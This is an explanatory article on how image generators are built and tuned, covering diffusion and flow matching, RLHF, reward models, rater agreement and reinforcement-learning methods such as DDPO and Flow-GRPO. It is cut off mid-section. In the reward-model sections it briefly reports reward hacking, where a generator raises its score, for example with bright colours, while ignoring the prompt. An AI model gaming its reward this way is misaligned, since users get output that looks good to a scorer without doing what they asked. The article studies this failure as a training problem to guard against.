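# Preference tuning and safety fine-tuning of image-generating models

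## How image generators work and where tuning enters

An image generator is a model that produces pictures, usually from a written request called a prompt. Developers train it on a very large collection of captioned images and then adjust it. Preference tuning steers it towards pictures that people rate higher. Safety fine-tuning makes it less likely to produce harmful material, such as sexual images of real people. Companies that offer a generator to the public often add separate software that may reword the prompt or block a picture.

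The prompt "a doctor talking to a patient" leaves open the doctor's age, sex and skin colour, the room, the style of the picture and how much the patient is wearing. The system has to fill in these details, and several of its parts can determine them.

### From a prompt to a picture

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, worked out a recipe on which later systems built. During training, the program takes a picture $x$ from the collection, picks one of 1,000 noise levels at random, and mixes the picture with random noise $\varepsilon$:

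$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $t$ is the noise level, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a number that falls from almost 1 at the lightest level to almost 0 at the heaviest, so $x_t$ ranges from a nearly clean picture to nearly pure static. A neural network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and predicts the noise $\varepsilon$. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, to reduce the squared error of that prediction. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and works down through the levels, at each step subtracting part of the predicted noise and adding a little fresh noise. The fresh noise makes each step a random draw, and reinforcement learning on diffusion models depends on this randomness.

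Ho and colleagues' models took no prompt and produced faces, churches or bedrooms, depending on the training set. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced a practical way to add text. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and restores them, first shrinks each image, and the model then denoises the compressed version, which takes much less computation. Cross-attention layers feed the prompt into the denoising network, so the words "doctor" and "patient" influence the picture while it is still mostly noise.

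Flow matching, which Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*, swaps the prediction of noise for the prediction of a velocity. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation in the New Era*, give the simplest version. Draw a straight line from a sample of noise $\varepsilon$ to a picture $x$, so that the point reached at time $t$, between 0 and 1, is

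$$x_t = (1-t)\,\varepsilon + t\,x$$

The velocity along this line is $x - \varepsilon$ everywhere, and the network learns to predict it from $x_t$ and $t$. To generate a picture, the program starts from a sample of noise, moves a short way in the predicted direction, and repeats with a new prediction until $t = 1$. Straight paths need fewer steps than the curved ones that diffusion follows. However, each line is straight only for a single pair of noise and picture. Many such lines pass near any given point, and the network learns their average velocity, so the path it follows can still bend. The standard procedure adds no noise along the way, so the same starting noise and prompt always give the same picture.

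An autoregressive generator produces an image the way a language model produces text, one token at a time. One example is LlamaGen, which Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Autoregressive Model Beats Diffusion*. Its tokenizer divides a picture of 256 by 256 pixels into a grid of 16 by 16 cells and replaces each cell with the closest of 16,384 entries in a learned codebook, so the picture becomes a sequence of 256 tokens. To generate a picture, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) predicts the tokens row by row, each from the encoded prompt and the tokens before it. A decoder turns the finished grid into pixels. Despite the paper's title, the models that Sun and colleagues released still trailed the best diffusion models of the time. OpenAI (2025), in an addendum to the GPT-4o system card, described the image generation inside ChatGPT as autoregressive,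 unlike its diffusion-based predecessor DALL·E.

An autoregressive generator assigns each token a probability, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole token sequence, just as in a language model. A diffusion model does not give this probability directly, and Ho and colleagues trained theirs on a bound instead. Tuning methods from language models that need the probability of an output are therefore easy to apply to autoregressive generators but take extra work to apply to diffusion models.

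### What a unified model adds

A unified model both understands images and text and generates images. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) sorts these models by how tightly their parts are joined. Chameleon converts images into tokens and uses one transformer to predict both text and image tokens. BAGEL also passes text and images through one transformer, but generates the image by diffusion. Qwen-Image joins its parts more loosely. A vision-language model processes the request and passes its internal representation to a separate diffusion network, which makes this design hard to distinguish from two models run in sequence.

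*Wan-Image* (2026), from Alibaba's Wan team, presents a unified model in commercial use. Its language-model component, the Planner, decides whether the user wants text, a picture or both. For a picture, the Planner writes a detailed description of what should appear, and a flow-based component, the Visualizer, draws from that description. With the doctor prompt, the Planner might choose a grey-haired woman with a stethoscope in a small consulting room before the Visualizer starts drawing. Because the Planner makes that choice, retraining the Visualizer would not remove it. Refusals can also come from the Planner, and the Wan team trained it partly to reduce unnecessary refusals of image requests.

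### The training stages

Pretraining comes first and makes up most of the training. The Qwen team at Alibaba pretrained its model for 700,000 steps at low resolution, then 250,000 at up to 2,048 pixels (*Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*, 2026). The network learns the patterns in its captioned images, including any that nobody chose. If most doctors in the collection are men in white coats, a model that fits the collection well will mostly draw doctors that way. Developers can intervene at this stage by leaving images out. The Qwen team, for example, filtered inappropriate content from the data before the first stage.

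Supervised fine-tuning continues the same kind of training on a small set of chosen examples. For Qwen-Image-2.0 it lasted about 10,000 steps, roughly one per cent of the number that came before, and used images that had passed strict filters and manual selection for aesthetic quality. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), a general account of how developers train such models, this stage mostly draws out and shapes abilities the model already has. The doctor in our example may come out better lit and in sharper focus, but may also drift towards whatever look the selectors liked, which could be that of a stock photograph.

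Chosen examples, however, show the model good pictures but never its own bad ones. If the generator tends to put six fingers around the stethoscope, no curated image will correct that directly. *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (2026) makes the broader point that supervised training does not fully capture preferences about composition, consistent style or overall appeal. Preference tuning addresses these by training the model on judgements of its own pictures, or on pairs in which people preferred one picture to another. The Qwen team used separate reward models, which score an image against its prompt, for aesthetics, fidelity to the prompt and the rendering of people, plus two more for editing. Although the reinforcement-learning stage for Wan-Image came late and was comparatively short, it raised the score in comparisons between models by 15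 to 50 per cent over the fine-tuned version, depending on the task.

Safety fine-tuning changes the generator's weights so that it produces less harmful output. It might make the model show the patient clothed, or make it unable to depict a particular real doctor when prompted by name. Its place in the training sequence varies, and some published recipes leave it out. The Qwen-Image-2.0 report, for example, describes filtering the training data but no separate safety stage.

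### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the main method of preference tuning, was used on language models before it was used on image generators. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues demonstrated it early on in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), drawing on work in simulated environments. They had GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, write four continuations of a passage from a book. Paid labellers picked the one that best fitted a target style, such as positive sentiment. The team trained a reward model on 5,000 of these choices to predict which continuation people would pick, then used reinforcement learning to adjust GPT-2 so that its continuations scored well. People preferred the tuned model's continuations to the original model's 86 per cent of the time.

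Tuning worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 comparisons, the tuned models mostly copied whole sentences from the article. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers had used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. A reward model learns such shortcuts along with the labellers' preferences.

In the notation of Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), whose survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* covers both language models and image generators, RLHF looks for the weights $\theta$ that maximise

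$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\rho,\;x\sim p_\theta(x\mid c)}\Big[\,r(c,x)\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)\big)\Big]$$

The prompt $c$ comes from a collection of prompts $\rho$, and $x$ is the text or picture that the model makes from it. The tuned model is $p_\theta(x\mid c)$, the probability of producing $x$ for that prompt, and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before tuning. The reward model's score is $r(c,x)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and outputs. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the tuned model has moved from the frozen copy. It is the average, over the tuned model's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become, and it is zero if nothing has changed. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this change. The objective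 is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence.

Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for penalising the tuned model for moving away from the original. The penalty keeps the outputs varied. It also keeps them close to the kind of output on which the reward model learned to judge, since its scores mean little for very different outputs. In their style tasks, the labellers judged only style, so only the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

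When $\beta$ is small, tuning can turn a slight preference in the reward scores into a near-total rule in the pictures, even if nobody intended it. The objective has an exact solution, which Ouyang, Xie and colleagues (2026) use for both diffusion and flow matching in *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation*. The ideal tuned model multiplies the original probability of each output by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the original generator draws male and female doctors equally often, and the reward model scores a picture half a point higher when the doctor is a man, all else being equal. The ideal tuned model then draws about 1.6 men for every woman with $\beta = 1$, and about 148 with $\beta = 0.1$. Real training may stop well short of this ideal, but it moves the model in the same direction.

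### Weights, prompt and surrounding checks

All the training described so far changes the weights of the generator or, in a unified model, those of the language half. A developer can also leave the generator unchanged and alter the prompt before it reaches the generator. Many services do this with a rewriter, a language model that expands a short request into a detailed one. *Qwen-Image-PE* (2026) kept the generator fixed and found that rewriting the prompts raised its overall benchmark score from 54.36 to 61.52, and its score for creative generation from 54.47 to 70.12. Someone who saw only the images could mistake gains of that size for an improvement in the generator.

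Preference tuning can be applied to the rewriter without changing the image generator. The Qwen team trained the rewriter for Qwen-Image-2.0 by reinforcement learning, with the generator frozen and a reward that depended partly on how the resulting pictures looked. Some rewriters act only on certain requests. Wan-Image's is limited to categories such as posters, diagrams and storyboards. It would probably leave "a doctor talking to a patient" unchanged, but it would expand "a poster of a doctor talking to a patient" into several hundred tokens of description, which might include the doctor's appearance.

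The remaining place is the set of checks around the generator, often called the safety stack. For ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI describes classifiers that can block a request before generation begins, others that screen uploaded images, and a last check on the finished picture before the user sees it. The model's September 2026 successor keeps the same foundations and adds safeguards, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*. These checks can withhold a finished picture, for instance if the patient has taken off a shirt for the examination, but they cannot change the doctor's age or soften the light.

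A technique from Ouyang and colleagues falls between these places. It steers a diffusion model while the model removes noise, using a small additional network that predicts the eventual reward and adjusts each step to increase it, without changing the generator's weights. In one-step generation, the results were comparable to those of fine-tuned models and took at least 60 per cent less computation. Cruder versions of this steering are hard to calibrate, because a weak push makes no visible difference and a strong one fills the picture with artefacts.

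In public discussion the word "tuning" can cover any of these steps, which causes confusion when something goes wrong. If a service shows a young white man for every request for a doctor, the cause could be the captioned images, the selectors' taste, a bias in the reward model, or a rewriter that keeps adding the words "young man". Each needs a different fix, and retraining the generator to correct a fault in the rewriter would be an expensive mistake. The Qwen team's system sorts failures by cause and handles each kind separately: more data where the model lacks knowledge, an adjusted reward where reinforcement learning fell short, and a better rewriter where the model could already draw the subject but the prompt did not convey it. The rewriter is the easiest cause to test for someone with access to the system, who can switch it off, send the same prompt with the same starting noise, and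 see whether the doctor changes. Someone outside the company sees neither the reworded prompt nor the blocked pictures, and so usually has to guess.

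## Reward models: turning human choices between images into a score

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every image the generator makes during training, far more than people could rate. Developers therefore train a reward model on cases in which a person saw two or more images for the same prompt and chose one.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, write it for images. With $r(c,x)$ again standing for the score of image $x$ for prompt $c$, the probability that a person prefers $x_1$ to $x_2$ is

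$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid c) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(c,x_1)-r(c,x_2))}}$$

If the scores are equal, each image has a 50 per cent chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring image a 73 per cent chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88 per cent.

During training, the network scores both images, and the formula turns the difference between the scores into a probability. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the image the person chose. Suppose the network gives two pictures of a doctor and a patient scores of 1.4 and 0.4. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first picture and 1.31 if they chose the second. In the second case, training adjusts the weights to narrow or reverse the gap.

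The formula uses only the difference between two images' scores, so adding 10 to the score of every image for one prompt would not change any predictions. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other images for the same prompt.

The half-point advantage for male doctors in the earlier example corresponds to raters choosing the man only 62 per cent of the time, yet tuning with a small $\beta$ could make the model generate male doctors almost every time.

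Bradley and Terry's formula uses one scale for everyone. A gap of 1 between two images' scores could mean that each person mildly prefers the first image, or that 73 per cent of people always want it and 27 per cent never do. *HPSv3*, a reward model from 2025 discussed below, allows for some of this noise by predicting a range for each score instead of a single value, but the range does not show who disagrees. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) treats differences between people as real and fits a separate reward to each of 631 people, using their past choices.

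### Where the choices come from

Some developers pay people to compare images. For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked trained annotators to rank four to nine images for each of 8,878 prompts written by real users. A ranking of nine images yields up to 36 pairs, and the full dataset contains 136,892 pairs.

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a web app where users typed a prompt, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one. They trained their reward model, PickScore, on 583,747 examples from 4,375 users. Because these users were judging images made from their own prompts, they knew what they wanted, which hired raters can only guess. But Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, calculated that 34.9 per cent of the examples used prompts that occurred more than 50 times.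 Kirstain and colleagues gave frequent prompts less weight in training to offset this repetition.

A commercial service can collect choices as a by-product of normal use, as Nathan Lambert described in Interconnects' *Multimodal LM roundup* in January 2024. Midjourney, an image-generation service, showed four images for each prompt and asked the user to select one to enlarge or vary. The selected image became the preferred one in the data, so each selection yields three pairs, one with each of the other images. Lambert noted that other suppliers had copied the design, though ChatGPT's version of DALL·E had not, probably to save computation.

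Midjourney's users picked their preferred images on the chat platform Discord, where outsiders could collect those picks. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) gathered 331,955 Midjourney images and used the picks directly as labels. Arena, a site where visitors vote between images from competing models, has a larger supply of human choices. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on about 5 million Arena votes, covering more than 100 generators, after filtering out careless voters.

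A click records which picture someone chose, but not why. Someone who asks for a doctor talking to a patient might pick the third of four pictures because the light was good, because they needed an older doctor for a leaflet, or because the other three had deformed hands. The training data look the same in each case. A Midjourney user may even have picked a picture that was promising but wrong, in order to make variations of it.

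To measure how hard it is to judge images without knowing what the user had in mind, Kirstain and colleagues asked friends and coworkers to predict the app users' choices from the prompt and the two images. They scored 68.0 per cent, against 56.8 per cent for random guessing, under a rule that gave partial credit for ties. PickScore scored 70.5 per cent. The paper calls this superhuman, but the people in the comparison had not written the prompts themselves.

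Preference data record which images users choose, but not whether the people depicted object. If a user names a real doctor and picks the most revealing of four images, the data favour that image even if the doctor would object. Individual choices also miss faults that appear only across many images. For example, a user can reasonably pick a male doctor each time, and the service may end up drawing only male doctors. In *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), annotators compared whole sets of images, which could in principle expose such a pattern. Their agreement was only fair to moderate, with kappa between 0.33 and 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

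### How far raters agree

Disagreement between raters limits how accurate any reward model can be. Xu and colleagues found that two of their annotators agreed on 65.3 per cent of pairs, and two researchers on 71.2 per cent. A perfect predictor can match a rater more often than two raters match each other, because it always picks the more popular image. If a share $p$ of people prefer that image, the predictor matches a random rater with probability $p$, while two random raters agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. If $p$ were the same for every pair, agreement of 65.3 per cent would put it at about 78 per cent. If people were unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the limit would be 65.3 per cent. A perfect predictor of these annotators' choices would therefore score between 65 and 78 per cent.

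Agreement depends heavily on which images are being compared. In Wu and colleagues' data, it ranged from about 62 per cent, for two weak generators of similar quality, to 93 per cent when one generator was plainly better. Preference tuning compares images from a single generator, so agreement there is probably nearer the bottom of that range.

Screening the raters raises agreement. Ma and colleagues admitted only people who matched professional artists' choices on at least 16 of 20 test pairs, and collected 9 to 19 judgements per pair. By their measure, average agreement was 76.5 per cent, compared with 59.9 per cent in the dataset behind HPSv2. Part of that gain may come from excluding people whose taste differs from the artists'. Raters find it harder to agree on ratings than on choices between images. In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), three raters gave the same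 rating on a five-point scale for about 25 per cent of samples, and were within one point of each other for about 85 per cent.

### From ImageReward to HPSv3

The reward models of 2023 started from networks that had learned to match images with captions. PickScore and HPSv2 fine-tuned CLIP, which turns an image and a text into two lists of numbers and measures how well the lists match. ImageReward used BLIP, a related network that combines the features of the image and the text before producing a score. The later HPSv3 started from Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model with about 7 billion parameters.

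Ma and colleagues report the accuracy of all four on held-out human choices from four datasets. The last column below comes from a harder test of 1,000 pairs in *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025). Accuracy is in per cent.

| Reward model | Human choices in its dataset | ImageReward test | Pick-a-Pic test | HPSv2 test | HPSv3 test | Multimodal RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
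| ImageReward (2023) | 137,000 | 65.1 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 | 54.0 |
| PickScore (2023) | 584,000 | 61.6 | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 | 58.6 |
| HPSv2 (2023) | 798,000 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 | 54.7 |
| HPSv3 (2025) | 1.17 million | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 | 60.2 |

An accuracy figure means little without the name of its test. HPSv2 scored 83.3 per cent on its own project's test but 54.7 per cent on the hardest one, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Scores in the ImageReward column changed little from 2023 to 2025, as we would expect if disagreement among the raters left little room for improvement.

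HPSv3's lead comes mainly from its larger starting network. When Ma and colleagues trained CLIP on the same data, it scored 63.5 per cent on the HPSv3 test, while the 7-billion-parameter model scored 76.9 per cent. Predicting a range for each score added only 0.6 points.

### Vision-language models as judges

A general vision-language model can judge images without training on preferences. A developer gives it the prompt, two images and written criteria, and asks which image is better. Because some models favour whichever image comes first, Hu and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders.

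They designed their test so that few errors could be blamed on ambiguous pairs. First they removed easy pairs, on which nine model judges almost all agreed. Three professional annotators then assessed each remaining pair. The team dropped pairs with strong disagreement or no clear winner, keeping about half. On the 1,000 text-to-image pairs they kept, annotators agreed 95.3 per cent of the time.

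Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with 74.4 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each reached 70.5, and the best open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, reached 64.1. All of them beat HPSv3, which was trained on more than a million human choices. Hu and colleagues suggest that the specialised reward models were trained on images from older generators and perform poorly on images from newer ones. Even Gemini 3 Pro fell about 20 points short of human agreement, a gap too large to blame on differences in taste.

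Training on preferences still helps when the starting model is the same. In *RationalRewards*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on this test from 59.4 to 64.2 per cent, level with a general model four times its size. Their reward model writes a critique, then gives separate marks from 1 to 4 for match to the prompt, physical and visual quality, and rendering of text. Collecting such critiques from people would have cost too much, so they showed a larger "teacher" model which image a person had chosen and had it write an explanation. They kept the explanation only if the teacher could use it to identify the chosen image after the answer was removed, which happened in about 72 per cent of cases. The smaller model learned to write similar explanations unaided. The explanations give plausible reasons for a choice, but the person may have had different ones.

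Gemini 3 Pro again came first in Wang and colleagues' comparison, which added a second benchmark. It scored 73.1 per cent on that benchmark, against 69.8 for RationalRewards. But the best judge is not necessarily the best reward for training. When scoring images one at a time, general models gave noticeably different marks to images of similar quality, and this noise disrupts reinforcement learning. As a training reward, the 8-billion-parameter RationalRewards outperformed the general 32-billion-parameter model on every generator the team tried.

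The headline accuracies also overstate how accurate the judges are for tuning. Gemini 3 Pro scored 79.7 per cent on pairs from two different generators but 70.4 per cent on pairs from the same generator, which is the comparison that tuning requires. Accuracy also depends on the source of the prompts. According to the supplement to *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026), the top judges reached 73 to 74 per cent on prompts from one collection, but no judge exceeded 66 per cent on prompts from another, WISE.

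Better judging leads to better pictures. Hu and colleagues had the generator FLUX make eight images per prompt and GPT-5 choose one, which raised FLUX's score on a separate benchmark from 73 to 79 per cent. Ban and colleagues varied the number of votes used to train the reward model. The tuned generator beat its original version in 53.7 per cent of comparisons when the reward model was trained on 10,000 votes, and in 64.2 per cent when it was trained on the full set.

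### What a single score mixes together

Suppose one picture of the doctor has beautiful light but no patient, and another is dull but shows both people. Anyone choosing between them must weigh beauty against faithfulness to the prompt, but the score reflects only the final choice. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) argues that reducing these judgments to a single score makes a reward hard to interpret and open to reward hacking, in which a generator raises the score by, for instance, using bright colours while ignoring the prompt.

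Su and colleagues tested how much the scores depend on the prompt by holding the image fixed and varying the text. The reward model had to score the correct caption above a wrong one, so the image's beauty could not affect the result. On captions about where objects stood, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 were right 50 to 52 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. HPSv3 was right 85.9 per cent of the time, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model that Su and colleagues treat as HPSv3's starting point, was right 97.0 per cent of the time. Ma and colleagues name the older Qwen2-VL-7B as the starting point, so the gap may partly come from differences between the two base models. However, Su and colleagues saw a similar drop in accuracy when they trained a small Qwen3 model on preferences themselves.

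Their explanation is that two images for one prompt usually differ in style, flaws and content at once, so a network can predict most choices from appearance alone. They added comparisons between two captions for the same image to the ordinary training data. The resulting reward model predicted human choices about as well as others. Reinforcement learning with it also produced better images on prompts that specify objects, colours and positions, with an average gain of 5.5 per cent over rival reward models.

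Realism and safety can also affect which images people prefer. Xu and colleagues' annotators rated each image for match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness before ranking the images overall, but the reward model learned only from the rankings, so harm lowered a score only where it changed someone's ranking. Pick-a-Pic removed prompts containing sexual phrases, which helps protect users and raters from sexual images but probably leaves few examples from which a reward model could learn to give such images low scores. Hu and colleagues leave preferences about safety and bias to future versions of their benchmark. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes an earlier benchmark, MJ-Bench, that tests judges separately on safety, social bias, image quality and match to the prompt.

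### Weighting separate rewards

Developers can instead score each quality separately, as the Qwen team did, and add up the results. The total then depends on how much weight each quality gets. The WISE benchmark, for example, weights consistency with the prompt at 0.7, realism at 0.2 and aesthetics at 0.1. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) uses WISE to compare versions of the image generator Janus-Pro. A version trained on the Human Preference Score got 0.296 for consistency, 0.452 for realism and 0.612 for aesthetics. A version trained on a reward for matching the prompt got 0.321, 0.475 and 0.506. The second version scores higher under the WISE weights, by 0.370 to 0.359, but the first would score higher with equal weights, by 0.453 to 0.434.

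The simplest training reward is a weighted sum of scores with fixed weights. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used one weight to set the balance between a rule-based score, such as whether software could read the requested words in the picture, and similarity to a reference image. Lambert similarly quotes Google's Gemini paper as using a weighted sum of scores for helpfulness, factuality and safety.

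Raw scores are difficult to add, because a reward that ranges from −10 to 10 will swamp one that ranges from 0 to 1. Ban and colleagues therefore rescale each reward within every training batch, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They combine three rescaled rewards:

$$R = z_{\text{preference}} + z_{\text{faithfulness}} + g\,z_{\text{constraint}}$$

The first comes from the Arena votes. For the second, a language model breaks the prompt into about 18 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the picture contains a patient, and a vision-language model answers them. The reward is the share of "yes" answers. The third works the same way but checks for things the user did not ask for. The switch $g$ is 1 if the prompt calls for strict adherence and 0 otherwise, so a picture of a country road in an Impressionist style may still include flowers that the prompt didn't mention.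 A further check cancels the preference reward when it detects a known form of reward hacking.

In tests on FLUX.2, an open generator, a Gemini model compared pictures from before and after tuning. The tuned generator's pictures won 50.7 per cent of comparisons when it was trained on the preference reward alone, 36.6 per cent with the faithfulness reward alone, and 58.9 per cent with both. Adding the constraint reward raised this to 64.2 per cent, but the figure was only 60.5 per cent when the constraint applied to every prompt, because the generator also removed harmless background detail. Each of these results comes from a single training run. In live voting on Arena, a version that averaged the weights of two runs scored 69 points above the original, which corresponds to winning about 60 per cent of direct comparisons on the usual Elo scale. The reward model was trained on earlier Arena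 votes, so the gain shows a good fit to that site's voters, whose taste may differ from other people's.

Setting all three weights in this formula to 1 is a choice about what matters. It makes one standard deviation of appeal count as much as one standard deviation of faithfulness, however large each is in a given batch. *AutoRubric-T2I* instead learns the weights from human choices, by finding which written criteria best predict them. Its weights therefore reflect what the raters cared about, and a patient's privacy would count only if it had influenced their choices.

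## Reinforcement learning on the steps that make an image

A reward model scores a finished picture, and training uses that score to adjust the generator's weights so that pictures like the high-scoring ones become more likely. A diffusion model does not directly give the probability of a finished picture, but the probability of each denoising step is simple to compute. In 2023, two research teams therefore applied reinforcement learning to the individual steps.

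### Denoising as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a series of decisions. In each state the system takes an action, which leads to a new state and sometimes earns a reward. The policy sets the probability of each action. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) described denoising in these terms. The state consists of the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image. The action is the next, slightly cleaner image, and the generator is the policy. The reward is zero at every step except the last, when the reward model scores the finished image.

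Each step of a standard diffusion sampler computes an average next image, $\mu_\theta$, and adds random noise of a fixed size $\sigma_t$. With $t$ counting down from $T$ (pure noise) to 0 (the finished picture), the next image follows a normal distribution:

$$p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=\mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t),\ \sigma_t^2 I\big)$$

A textbook formula gives the probability density of any such step. The probability of the finished picture would require adding up every route from noise to that picture, which nobody can do in practice. The policy gradient, the standard update in reinforcement learning, needs only the steps:

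$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r]=\mathbb{E}\left[r(c,x_0)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\right]$$

The gradient inside the sum is the change in the weights that would make a given step more likely. The program generates a batch of pictures, records every step, scores the results, and moves the weights along each step's gradient in proportion to the picture's score. Black and colleagues first subtracted the average score for the prompt and divided by the standard deviation, so that steps leading to below-average pictures became less likely. Making a step more likely means moving $\mu_\theta$ towards the image that the random noise produced at that step. If the noise moved the doctor's stethoscope to a better place and the picture scored well, the network learns to make that change itself.

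The formula holds only for pictures that the current weights produced, so without a correction each batch supports only one update. To reuse a batch, Black and colleagues multiplied each step's term by the ratio of the step's probability under the new weights to its probability under the old ones. This ratio becomes unreliable if the weights move far, so they clipped it, which removes the incentive to change a step's probability beyond a set range. They needed a tiny range, 0.0001 either way. If all 50 denoising steps reached the upper limit, the whole sequence would become only about 0.5 per cent more likely. They made four updates from each batch of 256 pictures.

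The team named the method DDPO, for denoising diffusion policy optimization, and tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open generator. They compared it with reward-weighted regression, an older method that retrains the generator on its own pictures, giving more weight to high-scoring ones. DDPO did better on all three rewards, which were small file size, large file size and predicted aesthetic quality. A further test, of DDPO alone, used prompts that put animals in unlikely situations, and the reward measured how closely a vision-language model's description of the picture matched the prompt. The original generator never produced a correct picture for some prompts, such as a dolphin riding a bike. It would probably never have improved if trained on that prompt alone, because no picture would have earned a useful reward. It improved because the team trained it on many prompts together, and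 skill carried over from the easier ones. Nearly all the pictures also became more like cartoons, although cartoon style was not part of the reward. A run took about four hours to reach 50,000 pictures on a TPU v4-64 pod, a cluster of Google's AI chips, plus eight graphics processors (GPUs) when the vision-language model supplied the reward.

DDPO had no KL penalty. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, worked on the same idea independently and added one. The RLHF objective penalises the distance between the tuned and original models' finished pictures, which again involves probabilities that nobody can compute. Fan and colleagues proved that the divergences of the separate steps add up to an upper bound on it:

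$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_0\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0\mid c)\big)\ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\big)\Big]$$

Each term on the right compares two normal distributions of equal spread, so it equals the squared distance between their averages divided by $2\sigma_t^2$. Keeping the sum small guarantees that the finished pictures stay close to the original model's. The penalty can be stricter than necessary, though, because it also increases when the model reaches the same pictures through different steps.

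With ImageReward as the reward, DPOK generally produced better images that matched the prompt more closely than supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of the model's own pictures. Black and colleagues later ran DDPO on DPOK's four test prompts, without any penalty, and it scored higher on all four. But for "four wolves in the park", a separate aesthetic score began to fall before the reward model had scored 25,000 pictures.

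### Adding randomness to flow matching

Both methods rely on random steps, but by 2025 many leading generators used flow matching, which has none. Without random steps, training has no alternative steps to compare, and calculating the ratio of new to old probabilities takes a lot of computation.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved this by changing the sampler during training. Flow matching follows an ordinary differential equation, $dx_t = v_\theta\,dt$, where $v_\theta$ is the predicted velocity. They replaced it with a stochastic differential equation, one that includes a random term. With time running from 0 (noise) to 1 (picture), as in the earlier account of flow matching, it reads

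$$dx_t=\Big[v_\theta-\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2(1-t)}\big(x_t-t\,v_\theta\big)\Big]dt+\sigma_t\,dw$$

The expression $x_t - t\,v_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise $\varepsilon$ in the current image. (Substituting $x_t=(1-t)\varepsilon+t\,x$ and $v_\theta=x-\varepsilon$ leaves $\varepsilon$.) The new equation removes some extra noise at each moment, while the random term $\sigma_t\,dw$ adds fresh noise. Liu and colleagues chose the two amounts so that their effects on the overall distribution cancel. At every time $t$, the images taken together have the same distribution as before (the same "marginals"). A given starting noise no longer leads to one particular picture, but the overall distribution of pictures is unchanged, so training starts from the generator the developer already had.

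The match is exact only for infinitely small steps and a perfect network. With 40 steps, the random and deterministic samplers produced equally good-looking pictures. With 10 steps, the random sampler shifted colours and blurred details. Liu and colleagues still used 10 steps during training and kept 40 for normal use, which made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward. Poor pictures are good enough for training because the method only compares them with one another, and all of them have the same blur. Adding too little noise slows learning because the pictures in a group barely differ, while adding too much ruins the pictures so badly that none gets a reward.

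### Comparing pictures within a group

The second half of the name Flow-GRPO stands for group relative policy optimization, a method that researchers first developed for language models. Since scores are comparable only within one prompt, training needs a baseline for each prompt. Older methods train a second network to predict it. GRPO generates a group of $G$ pictures from the same prompt and uses the group's own average. The advantage of picture $i$ is

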